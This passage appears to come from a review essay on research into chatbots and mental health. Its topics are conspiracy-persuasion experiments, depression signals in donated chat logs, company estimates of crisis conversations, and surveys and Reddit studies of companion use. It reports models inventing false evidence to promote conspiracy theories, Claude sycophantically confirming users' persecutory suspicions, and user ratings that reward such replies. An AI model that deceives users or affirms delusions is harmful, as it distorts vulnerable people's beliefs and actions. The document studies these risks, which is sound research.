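After the assassination attempt on Trump, the chatbot relied less on facts than in debates about older theories. It more often urged caution while little was known, and more often asked questions, such as what evidence would count against the suspicion. A chatbot could ask Dana that too, but these results apply to her only while her suspicion is still open to doubt and not yet a delusion. Chatbots that correct people can also be wrong. In 34 conversations, the chatbot wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered.

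The evidence that such corrections make people more skeptical later is mixed. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But after the Kirk experiment, a planned follow-up of 872 people found no effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan. General belief in conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but when the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned, the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

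### Raising false beliefs

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to invent evidence in three of the four experiments. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. The standard version was nearly as effective in both directions. After a single conversation, one participant went from 49 to 99 percent sure that the government controls behavior with aircraft trails.

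The fourth experiment used newer models, which were free to lie when arguing for the theory:

| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief (points) | Supporting claims that were false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Claude made false claims about half as often as Grok and Gemini but was at least as persuasive, so persuasion does not seem to require frequent false claims. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief by 4.6 points by presenting suggestive facts without their context. Selected true facts can therefore mislead real people as well as the simulated users in the Bayesian model, though here they had much less effect than invented ones.

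These chatbots were instructed to persuade, unlike sycophantic chatbots. The experiments show how much a chatbot can sway an undecided person in a five-to-ten-minute conversation, but not how often ordinary products do so.

Then all participants whose chatbot had argued for a theory learned that the chatbot might have lied, and a second chatbot corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. This is encouraging, but outside a study nobody tells users they have just been misled. The correction also came within minutes, before anyone could tell friends about the theory or form other beliefs based on it.

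### Paranoia, hostility and support for violence

No published randomized experiment appears to have tested whether chatbots make people paranoid or give them delusion-like ideas. The closest evidence comes from surveys. Buck and Maheux asked young adults whether AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them. Seventeen percent of those at elevated risk of psychosis agreed at least somewhat, compared with 3.1 percent of those at low risk. A trial could ask the same questions before and after a period of chatbot use to test whether the chatbot caused such beliefs.

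Experiments on hostility have mostly tried to reduce it. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), which analyzed 679 Democrats, a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot playing a Republican made participants feel less hostile toward Republicans. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used a chatbot that claimed to belong to one party and then took an unexpected position. If a chatbot can lower hostility by sounding like a reasonable opponent, it can presumably also raise it by confirming users' worst beliefs about their opponents, but these experiments don't test that.

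The Kirk experiment included four questions about whether political violence, threats and harassment are ever justified. Debunking made no difference to average support, which was 12.1 out of 100 after the debunking conversation and 12.0 after the one about cats and dogs. Support was already so low that it could not have fallen much. The experiment did not test whether support would rise after a conversation with a chatbot that argued for a conspiracy.

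### From an opinion to an act

Chatbots can change what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbot conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared a chatbot with professional fundraisers who had a median experience of about 10,000 conversations. The chatbot was better at getting people to give real money to charity.

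But changes in opinion are a poor guide to changes in behavior. In the petition study, people who learned more changed their opinions more but were no more likely to act. Similarly, in the conspiracy experiments, Claude, Grok and Gemini raised belief considerably, but the share of people willing to post in favor of the theory rose by only four to nine percentage points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The posts were mock ones, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories. People may hesitate to say in public what they half believe in private, so researchers can't assume that a fixed share of a change in belief turns into conduct.

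Signing a petition takes seconds and carries no penalty, whereas an attacker has to prepare, overcome fear and moral objections, and not change his mind for hours or days. On the other hand, these experiments mostly tested a single short conversation, while Dana talked to her chatbot for three weeks.

Attacks, like suicides, are too rare to measure in a trial of feasible size, so researchers would have to infer a chatbot's effect on them from changes in belief. This assumes that people persuaded by a chatbot that they are being persecuted are as likely to attack as people who came to believe it without one, but nobody knows whether that is true.

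Ethical safeguards limit what experiments on belief can show. Cheng and colleagues chose low-stakes conflicts and told participants afterwards that the researchers had decided in advance which side the chatbot would take. Before the session ended, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues corrected everyone they had misled. These safeguards were necessary, but because of them, nobody knows whether a false belief encouraged by a chatbot would last two months, as the corrections did.

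Researchers could avoid part of the problem by reversing the design. They could recruit people who already discuss a grievance with a chatbot and randomly give half of them a version that asks for evidence and raises the other person's point of view. Nobody would receive a more agreeable chatbot than the one they already had. After a month, the researchers could ask the participants and, with permission, the people they had quarreled with whether anyone had apologized, sent a threatening message or broken off contact.

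## Conversation data from ordinary users

In experiments, people mostly discuss what the researchers ask them to. To learn what users tell chatbots when nobody has set the topic, researchers need conversations from everyday use. Researchers can collect these through data donation, in which volunteers export and share their chat histories and fill out a questionnaire. They can then compare the chats with the questionnaire answers.

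For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected 187,093 conversations this way from 766 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. They found the volunteers through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Unlike the 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues analyzed, these people did not volunteer because something had gone wrong.

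Each volunteer completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about eight symptoms of depression, such as low mood and poor sleep. People rate each symptom from 0 to 3 by how often it bothered them in the past two weeks, so totals run from 0 to 24. A total of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms but is not a diagnosis. In this sample, 195 people scored 10 or more and 571 scored lower.

### What people with more symptoms talk about

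The typical person in the higher-scoring group had 101 conversations in their history, against 106 in the lower-scoring group. People with more symptoms therefore didn't use ChatGPT more often, but they did use it differently:

| Average per person | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations about problems with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% |
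| Conversations showing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations showing sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Words such as "I" and "me", per 1,000 words | 25.3 | 30.8 |
| Health-related replies that recommend a professional | 16.0% | 16.9% |

The higher-scoring group also sought emotional support in 11.3 percent of conversations, compared with 5.3 percent for the lower-scoring group. Both figures are too high for ChatGPT use in general because they come from a subset in which half the conversations were about health.

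A language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the labels for topics, loneliness, support seeking and replies, and Sehgal and colleagues did not validate them. The times and word counts don't depend on those labels. But trouble sleeping is one of the eight symptoms on the questionnaire, so some people may have scored higher and chatted at night because they had insomnia. Shift work or caring for a baby could also explain late use.

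Most chat histories went back much further than the two weeks the questionnaire covers. When Sehgal and colleagues looked only at the 14 days before the survey, mental health took up 6.7 percent of conversations in the higher-scoring group and 3.2 percent in the other, a gap only slightly wider than over the full histories. If people's chats closely followed their current mood, the gap should have widened more, unless most of the higher-scoring group had been depressed for months. But the typical person had only seven conversations in those two weeks, so this comparison is rough.

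ChatGPT recommended a doctor or other professional about equally often in both groups. Sehgal and colleagues see this as a possible gap in its safeguards, because the higher-scoring group disclosed more and asked for more support. But about 70 percent of the conversations behind these rates were about health in general rather than mental health, and whether a rash needs a doctor has little to do with depression. After adjustment for topic, model and other differences, the rate was 2.6 percentage points higher in the higher-scoring group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The rates are calculated per reply, so someone who brings up mental health twice as often would presumably get more referrals overall.

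The study found little sign that ChatGPT flatters depressed people more than others. ChatGPT agreed uncritically somewhat more often with the higher-scoring group, but this difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment. People with more symptoms may raise more of the subjects on which ChatGPT tends to agree with everyone.

### Why the words are a poor test for depression

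Sehgal and colleagues also trained a model to predict from word use alone whether someone had scored 10 or more, then tested it on people left out of the training. The best version counted categories of words in the user's own messages, such as pronouns and words for anxiety. Its precision, the share of flagged people who really had raised scores, was 0.341. Its recall, the share of people with raised scores whom it flagged, was 0.487. Those two numbers imply roughly the following:

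| | Score of 10 or more | Score below 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged (279 people) | 95 | 184 |
| Not flagged (487 people) | 100 | 387 |

The model missed more than half of the people with raised scores. Overall, 25 percent of people had raised scores, compared with 34 percent of those the model flagged and 21 percent of those it did not. The model classified 63 percent of people correctly, fewer than the 75 percent it would have classified correctly by flagging no one.

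A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more people. To judge a model across all possible thresholds, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with raised symptoms than to a randomly chosen person without them. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. This model scored 0.591, which is probably slightly too high because it was the best result from several versions.

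Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the signal is too weak to justify silently screening people's private histories. Their model used only words, so one that also used topics and times of day might do better. But the differences in the table above are also modest, and the two groups overlap heavily on every measure, with plenty of people writing about themselves at midnight without being depressed.

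The result supports the warning by Morrin and colleagues that nobody can reliably infer a mental state from a transcript. The model had typically about 100 conversations per person to work from, yet it performed only slightly better than chance. However, the PHQ-8 has no question about suicidal thoughts, and a stated plan to die is much clearer evidence than a pronoun count.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

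Companies have far more conversations than any researcher could collect through donations. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what percentage of users show signs of three kinds of trouble. The company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing such conversations. Outside clinicians reviewed the guides, and an automated system then looked for matching conversations in actual use. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

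| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

In the suicide row, the share of users includes only explicit signs of potential planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The three groups can't be added together because some users belong to more than one.

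If the rates still held for the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026, they would correspond to 840,000, 1.8 million and 1.8 million people a week, though OpenAI's total may count some people more than once. The number of people affected over a year is even less certain. The yearly share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania would be 0.07 percent if the same users showed them every week, and about 3.6 percent if different users did each week.

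The estimates also don't measure how many users are ill or suicidal. In 2024, about one in eight young adults in the United States (12.6 percent of those between 18 and 25) seriously considered suicide, according to a figure quoted by Platformer. That figure covers a whole year and includes people with no plan, so it should be much higher than the estimate of 0.15 percent. Still, the difference is so large that many users with suicidal thoughts probably don't mention them explicitly to ChatGPT in a given week.

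### Small errors and rare conditions

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, because small differences in measurement matter a great deal when the condition is rare. The share of users that a system flags is

flagged share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Suppose 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system finds 80 percent of them, or 560. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 100 people, and the flagged share is 0.066 percent, close to the true 0.07 percent. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it is still right about 99.9 percent of unaffected users, but it adds about 1,000 people, and the flagged share is 0.16 percent, more than twice the true share.

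About 36 percent of the second system's flags would be correct, only slightly more than the depression model's 34 percent. The depression model reached 34 percent despite wrongly flagging about a third of the people without raised scores, because a quarter of its sample had raised scores.

A company can correct its estimate by having clinicians review samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. Reviewing the unflagged sample takes the most work. In the example, the system misses 140 users among nearly a million it didn't flag, so clinicians would have to read the chats of about 7,000 unflagged users to find one it had missed. OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its detection system and doesn't say whether the percentages are corrected for errors. It reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time, but they were judging ChatGPT's replies, not whether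 users showed signs of illness.

OpenAI does not appear to have updated the three percentages since 2025, when Platformer hoped it would publish new figures within six months to a year. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes high-risk conversations as rare but gives no figure. In October 2026 the company released its first report on teenagers' use. According to a Chinese article based on Reuters, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and under 2 percent used it for more than three hours at a stretch. Nearly half of those who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI treats this as evidence that its measures work, but some would have stopped in that time anyway, and the article gives no comparison with similar chats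 without a reminder.

### Emotional conversations with Claude

Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to study its users' conversations. A language model labels the chats, sorts them into groups and summarizes each group, so that staff can see patterns without reading individual chats. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million randomly sampled conversations. It excluded writing tasks such as stories and kept the 131,484 conversations (2.9 percent of the sample) in which people sought coaching, counseling, company, relationship advice or similar support. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 percent of all conversations.

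A later Anthropic analysis of a million conversations found that about 6 percent asked for personal advice, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* The later category also includes questions about careers and personal finance, so the higher figure doesn't mean that emotional use doubled.

In the 2025 study, Claude resisted or refused something in fewer than 10 percent of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. Anthropic also had a model rate the tone of users' messages from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). On average, users' last three messages in a conversation were slightly more positive than their first three. Anthropic takes this to suggest that Claude generally avoids reinforcing negative emotional patterns.

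The evidence for that is weak. People often begin by describing a problem and then turn to what to do about it, which sounds less negative whether or not they feel better. Anthropic mentions this possibility in a footnote. A small number of conversations can also go badly without changing the average much. A more positive tone can even be a symptom. The London patient's conversation, in which he asked ChatGPT whether he had "completed life", might well have counted as one that ended happily. Anthropic did not examine delusions in this study and left them for separate research.

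### Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to study delusions, among other things. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest on four levels from none to severe. One rating covered the potential to distort the user's picture of reality. At the severe level, Claude confirms a delusional belief or supplies made-up information. The larger model also checked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

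| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.33% | 5,000 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

These are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's shares of users. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. That assumes other chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar users, but the researchers expect rates to differ substantially between companies.

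The paper reports that more than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe), because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on those that humans rated severe. The test is therefore weak evidence that the severe counts are accurate. The initial screening also excluded about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe.

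Claude distorted users' beliefs mostly by agreeing with what they already thought, and seldom by inventing facts. The most common subject was what other people think or feel. In one group of conversations, users suspected that colleagues, relatives or the government were targeting them. Claude treated ordinary events at work or technical glitches as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED". The users built on each reply, and their stories grew more elaborate.

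These conversations closely resemble Dana's. They show that Claude sometimes reinforced such suspicions in December 2025, but not how the suspicions would have developed without it. The researchers also examined each conversation separately. If Dana had started a new chat every night, they would have treated her three weeks as about 20 unrelated conversations, and might have rated each one mild.

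These studies come closest to recording consequences when they look for signs that users adopted a distorted belief. Some users wrote that they had ended relationships, filed documents or confronted supposed conspirators. Sharma and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound, since people who act on a false belief may never come back and tell Claude. This is plausible, but labeling errors could also inflate rates this small. For example, a user who restated a belief they already held might be labeled as someone Claude had persuaded.

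In a separate set of more than 500,000 chats that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was not higher for conversations in which users had acted against their own values, where they often expressed regret. This is further evidence that a company training on such ratings may reward the wrong replies.

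The share of rated chats with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Two new Claude models came out around then, but the increase was spread over several months. More vulnerable people may have started using Claude or rating its replies, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

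### Heavy users and voice conversations

Rates per conversation can also hide how few people account for the emotional conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the usage study that accompanied the MIT and OpenAI trial, linked conversations to individual users. The team built 25 classifiers, each of which used a language model to answer one question, such as whether the user is seeking support or whether the chatbot uses a pet name. They ran the classifiers on more than three million conversations without any person reading the chats.

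The researchers focused on people who ranked among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day. Even among roughly 6,000 of these heavy users, most almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few users did so in more than half of their conversations. A random sample of conversations would include only a handful from a user like that, and researchers could not tell that they came from the same person.

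The study also shows that usage data can mislead about causes. In an earlier sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotion than text users. They conclude that people looking for emotional contact choose voice. Without the trial, researchers could not have distinguished this selection from an effect of the voice.

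The team also tracked how often the classifiers fired for each heavy user over time. The rate stayed about the same or fell for most of these users, but rose for a small group. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives had caused the rise, because OpenAI knows little about its users beyond what they type.

### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can repeat these counts, because only the companies have the conversations. The companies also decide what to count and whether to publish the result. Some of the numbers they publish are unflattering, such as Anthropic's rising trend, but outsiders can't tell what they have left out.

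Both companies have released some of their classifier instructions, so researchers could run those classifiers on donated histories and compare the labels with questionnaires or medical records. This would give independent error rates for the more common labels, such as loneliness. Measuring them for psychosis would require far more donors. At OpenAI's rate, a group of 766 people would include someone with possible signs of psychosis or mania only about every other week, and people having a psychotic episode are unlikely to sign up on Prolific.

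All these data describe who says what to a chatbot but rarely show what happened next. If a user writes about suicide and never logs in again, the company can't tell from the chats whether that person got help, switched to another chatbot or died. The donated histories have a similar limit because Sehgal and colleagues measured depression only once. Researchers have to question the same people again to find out whether their symptoms change after they confide in a chatbot.

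## Repeated surveys and public posts

Surveying the same people twice can show whether heavy chatbot use comes before a change in how they feel. For *Living with AI Companions*, a Stanford-led team surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users in the United States between September 2024 and September 2025, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The team measured wellbeing as the average of six ratings from 1 to 7, including mood, loneliness and belonging. It also measured how large a part chatbots played in people's daily lives (called "intensity"), how much people used them for companionship, and how freely people told them personal things.

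### From companionship to less company

The researchers propose that people who use chatbots intensively keep doing so, that this leaves them less time with other people, and that less time with people lowers their wellbeing.

The data support the first step well. People who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity at the start scored 0.43 standard deviations higher a year later. They scored 0.32 higher on companionship use, after the researchers adjusted for whether companionship had been their main reason for using chatbots at the start. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using chatbots. The researchers counted their use as zero, and leaving them out made little difference to the results.

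For the other two steps, a person one standard deviation higher on intensity at the second survey spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people face to face. One standard deviation more of such time went with wellbeing about 0.14 higher. The effect along the whole path is the product of the two:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The results for companionship use and disclosure were also −0.02. That is about 0.03 points on the seven-point wellbeing scale, which is too small to notice.

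The paper's estimates don't support its abstract's claim that the links between chatbot use and wellbeing "were mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction". For intensity of use, a link of −0.06 remained after the researchers accounted for in-person time, more than twice as large as the part that in-person time explained. The remaining link was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero.

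The direction of the link is also uncertain, because the researchers asked about in-person time only at the second survey. A close friend moving away, for example, could explain less time with people, lower wellbeing and more chatbot use. The equation for in-person time has no separate term for wellbeing at the start, so part of the link could come from people who were already unhappy.

As a further check, the researchers replaced people's chatbot use at the second survey with a weighted mix of their use at both surveys. The link to later wellbeing weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. One would expect this if people use chatbots more when they feel bad, but it would also happen if only recent use matters. The French trial is better evidence that chatbots displace time with other people, because it assigned chatbot use at random and also found that people assigned to use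 chatbots spent less time with friends and family.

### Correcting for the 63 percent who did not return

The second survey lacked responses from 743 of the original participants. The researchers could not contact about 700 of them because they were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment website. Roughly nine in ten of the original participants they could still reach took part.

People with higher intensity or wellbeing were less likely to return for the second survey. The odds of returning fell by about 37 percent for each standard deviation of intensity and about 27 percent for each standard deviation of wellbeing. Average wellbeing dropped from 4.8 in the first survey to 4.4 in the second, and some of that drop must come from happier people leaving the sample.

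The researchers used a method called a Heckman correction. They first estimated each person's probability of returning from age, chatbot use, wellbeing and other answers. From that they calculated

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability of returning and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at the same point. λ estimates how strong a person's unmeasured reasons for returning must have been, given that the person did return. Someone with a 70 percent chance needed little extra push, so λ is 0.50. For someone with a 37 percent chance, it is 1.02. Adding λ to the wellbeing equations adjusts for those unmeasured reasons, if they also affect wellbeing.

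The method needs a variable that affects whether people return but is not otherwise connected to the outcome. The best candidate is the number of earlier Prolific tasks people had completed, which was the strongest predictor of returning. Each standard deviation increase was associated with roughly double the odds. But someone who has filled out thousands of online surveys may well be out of work or spend a lot of time at home alone, and either could affect both wellbeing and time with other people. The correction is better than ignoring the dropouts, but the effects are so small that a modest error in the correction could matter.

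A single survey had more positive results. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who talk to AI socially into five groups by their type of bond with it. The most closely bonded group, 6.5 percent of the sample, was the least lonely, with an average loneliness score of 2.6 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group that treated the AI most like an object. The type of bond explained 34 percent of the variation in feeling close and cared for, but only 4 percent of the variation in loneliness. The 34 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the survey asked how interacting with the AI affected those feelings, and people fond of their chatbot will naturally answer positively. People who form bonds easily may also have both closer bonds with chatbots and more friends, which could explain why the most bonded group was less lonely.

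### Why people with suicidal thoughts tell a chatbot

Few people in these samples are likely to be in crisis. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had recent mental health problems. About half (51.5 percent) had wished to be dead or thought of killing themselves during that year. Most (71.3 percent) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

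They could choose several reasons for turning to a chatbot instead of a person:

| Reason | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Did not want to burden or worry someone | 62.4% |
| Feared judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional help | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional help soon enough | 29.2% |
| Thought the problem was not serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
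| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

One participant worried that going into hospital would leave a husband with Alzheimer's disease without anyone to look after him. The questionnaire listed more reasons about relationships than about access to care, which biases any comparison between the two. Still, participants also most often named not wanting to be a burden as their most important reason. The answers make Sophie Rottenberg's silence toward her therapist and parents seem less unusual. They also suggest that cheaper therapy alone would not move many of these conversations from chatbots to people.

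More than half of the participants often used chatbots to get through intense distress, and slightly more used them to make sense of a particular event or thought. About three quarters found the conversations helpful often or very often, while 3 percent found them harmful that often. Help with organizing thoughts had one of the most consistent links to good outcomes. Among the 98 people who answered a question about delaying action on suicidal or self-harm urges, those whose chatbots more often helped them organize their thoughts also reported delaying more often (a correlation of 0.39). Of the 107 who considered staying safe from such urges very important, 61 percent said AI often helped them do it.

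Varadarajan and colleagues asked whether a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalized harmful behavior, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Overall, 54 percent reported at least one of these harms. The share was 44.1 percent among people with no active suicidal thoughts and 66.7 percent among those with such thoughts. Of the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital that year, 19 reported at least one. People with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as the rest, but they relied on chatbots more.

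The subjects people discussed with chatbots might explain these differences, though how often they used chatbots did not. A person in danger raises dangerous subjects more often, which gives a chatbot more chances to answer badly, and the survey did not count how often those subjects came up. The survey answers also depend on what people remembered and how they judged it.

Nearly everyone who had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support thought it should do so. But people who received this suggestion more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional or someone they trusted. Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds of contacting a trusted person (95 percent interval 1.34 to 3.49). This may be partly because users who have friends mention them, and the chatbot then suggests talking to them.

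Participants also ranked six possible replies to a user who says they are thinking of killing themselves. Those without suicidal thoughts ranked replies that offered crisis resources or a human contact 1.3 places higher, on average, than replies that continued the conversation. The gap was 0.5 places among people with suicidal thoughts and almost zero among those with two or more signs of risk. Immediate connection to a person was the first choice of 21.8 percent and the last choice of 24.8 percent. Participants ranked replies for an imagined situation, and the reply people prefer may not be the one that keeps them safe. The survey can't include anyone who died, and it has no comparison group of people in similar trouble who never used a chatbot.

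### Reddit posts as a substitute for an experiment

Public posts have one advantage over questionnaires: people wrote them at the time, often long before anyone thought of studying them. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such posts to compare Reddit users before and after they started using the companion chatbot Replika.

The researchers searched Replika's largest Reddit forum for people who wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep" and found 3,451. They used the date of each person's first post or comment in any Replika forum as the date the person started using Replika, then collected everything the person had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after that date.

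For comparison, they collected posts by people from three kinds of forum: those about ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude; those about voice assistants such as Alexa; and those about films and cute animals. The last group had no start dates, so each person in it was given an arbitrary one, with these dates spread over time like the real ones.

To find comparison users who resembled the Replika users, Yuan and colleagues estimated each person's propensity score, the probability of being a Replika user given how much they posted, which words they used and how often they sounded depressed or lonely. They then compared people with similar scores, which left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group. The largest remaining difference between the groups on any of these features was 0.23 standard deviations, just within the researchers' limit of 0.25, but many statisticians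 would want it below 0.1.

To score the language, they used programs trained on forums about loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress and suicide. Each program estimates what share of a person's posts resemble posts from such a forum. Another program counts words in categories, such as words about other people. In its simplest form, the comparison is a difference in differences:

effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison users after − before)

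This removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as Replika users always having been lonelier. Relative to the comparison groups, Replika users' signs of loneliness were 63 to 106 percent higher and their signs of suicidal thoughts 28 to 52 percent higher. They also used 10 to 13 percent more words about other people. Signs of depression were 6 percent higher than among the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude users but no different than among the voice-assistant users. Signs of anxiety were 20 percent lower than among the voice-assistant users.

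The average change within each group makes the large numbers easier to judge. The paper gives no units, but the figures appear to be proportions, so 0.03 would be a 3 percent rise.

| Signs in posts | Replika | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | Voice assistants | Films and animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | +0.03 | −0.43 | −0.47 | −0.30 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +0.12 | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.17 |
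| Depression | +0.08 | +0.03 | +0.18 | −0.04 |
| Anxiety | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Words about other people | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Nearly all of the gap in loneliness arose because the comparison users sounded much less lonely in the second year, while Replika users sounded hardly lonelier than before. Replika may have kept its users from recovering as the others did, but the matching could produce the same pattern even if Replika had no effect. Suppose a film fan who normally sounds lonely in 2 percent of posts has a bad year and reaches 5 percent. The study would match him with a Replika user who is always at 5 percent. The next year he returns to 2 percent while the Replika user stays at 5, which makes Replika seem harmful. This problem affects the result on suicidal thoughts less, because Replika users' own posts changed too.

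A user's first post in a Replika forum is also an unreliable start date, because it may come months after they first used the app, and people often join a forum because something has gone wrong. In early 2023, Replika abruptly removed its erotic role-play feature, which distressed many users. An existing user who joined the forum to complain would be counted as a new user who then got worse.

Only the year after the start can include posts in the Replika forums. Yuan and colleagues describe collecting people's whole histories and don't mention removing those posts. If someone writes there that Replika keeps them company on lonely evenings, the program may score them as lonelier than when they wrote about football, even if they feel no different. Rescoring the posts without the Replika forums would be a simple test of this.

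Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots, who may not have been among the people whose posts they analyzed. The interviews suggest how a chatbot could both comfort people and leave them lonelier. Several interviewees valued being able to say anything at any hour without judgment, and one used a character to rehearse a difficult conversation with a friend. Another said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me," and described resolving to go out, then staying in bed and chatting. A third interviewee had nobody to reach out to when a chatbot suggested reaching out to more people. Some felt uncomfortable telling others about their use, and one said that most people she had tried to introduce to chatbots had responded negatively. These accounts make it plausible that chatbots could leave people lonelier by leading them to withdraw from others. But interviews with 18 current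 users can't show how common this is, and the study excluded people who had tried a companion chatbot and stopped using it.

### Forums about dependency

The Replika forums attract people who like the product enough to talk about it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) studied 2,428 posts from two forums with the opposite slant, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. Language models sorted the posts into 14 themes, which the researchers grouped under five headings.

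The largest group of posts, on difficulties with self-regulation, covered dependency, relapse, recovery and mental harm. One user had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with a single chatbot and felt pushed away when an update changed its behavior. Others described deleting their accounts and rebuilding a routine of exercising and seeing people. A separate emotion-detection program found the most sadness and disgust in this group, and more fear in posts about losing control to AI.

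Zhu and colleagues report that self-regulation accounts for 38.57 percent of all posts. But the counts in their paper add up to only 1,185 posts, and the percentage comes from dividing 457 by that total. As a share of the full 2,428 posts, 457 is about 19 percent. Neither percentage is an estimate of how common dependency is among chatbot users, because a forum about chatbot addiction attracts many posts about it, and the overall share depends on how many posts came from each forum. The study is more useful as a description of what dependency feels like to people who say they have it, including the distress a company can cause by changing a chatbot they are attached to.

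### Who posts, and whether to quote them

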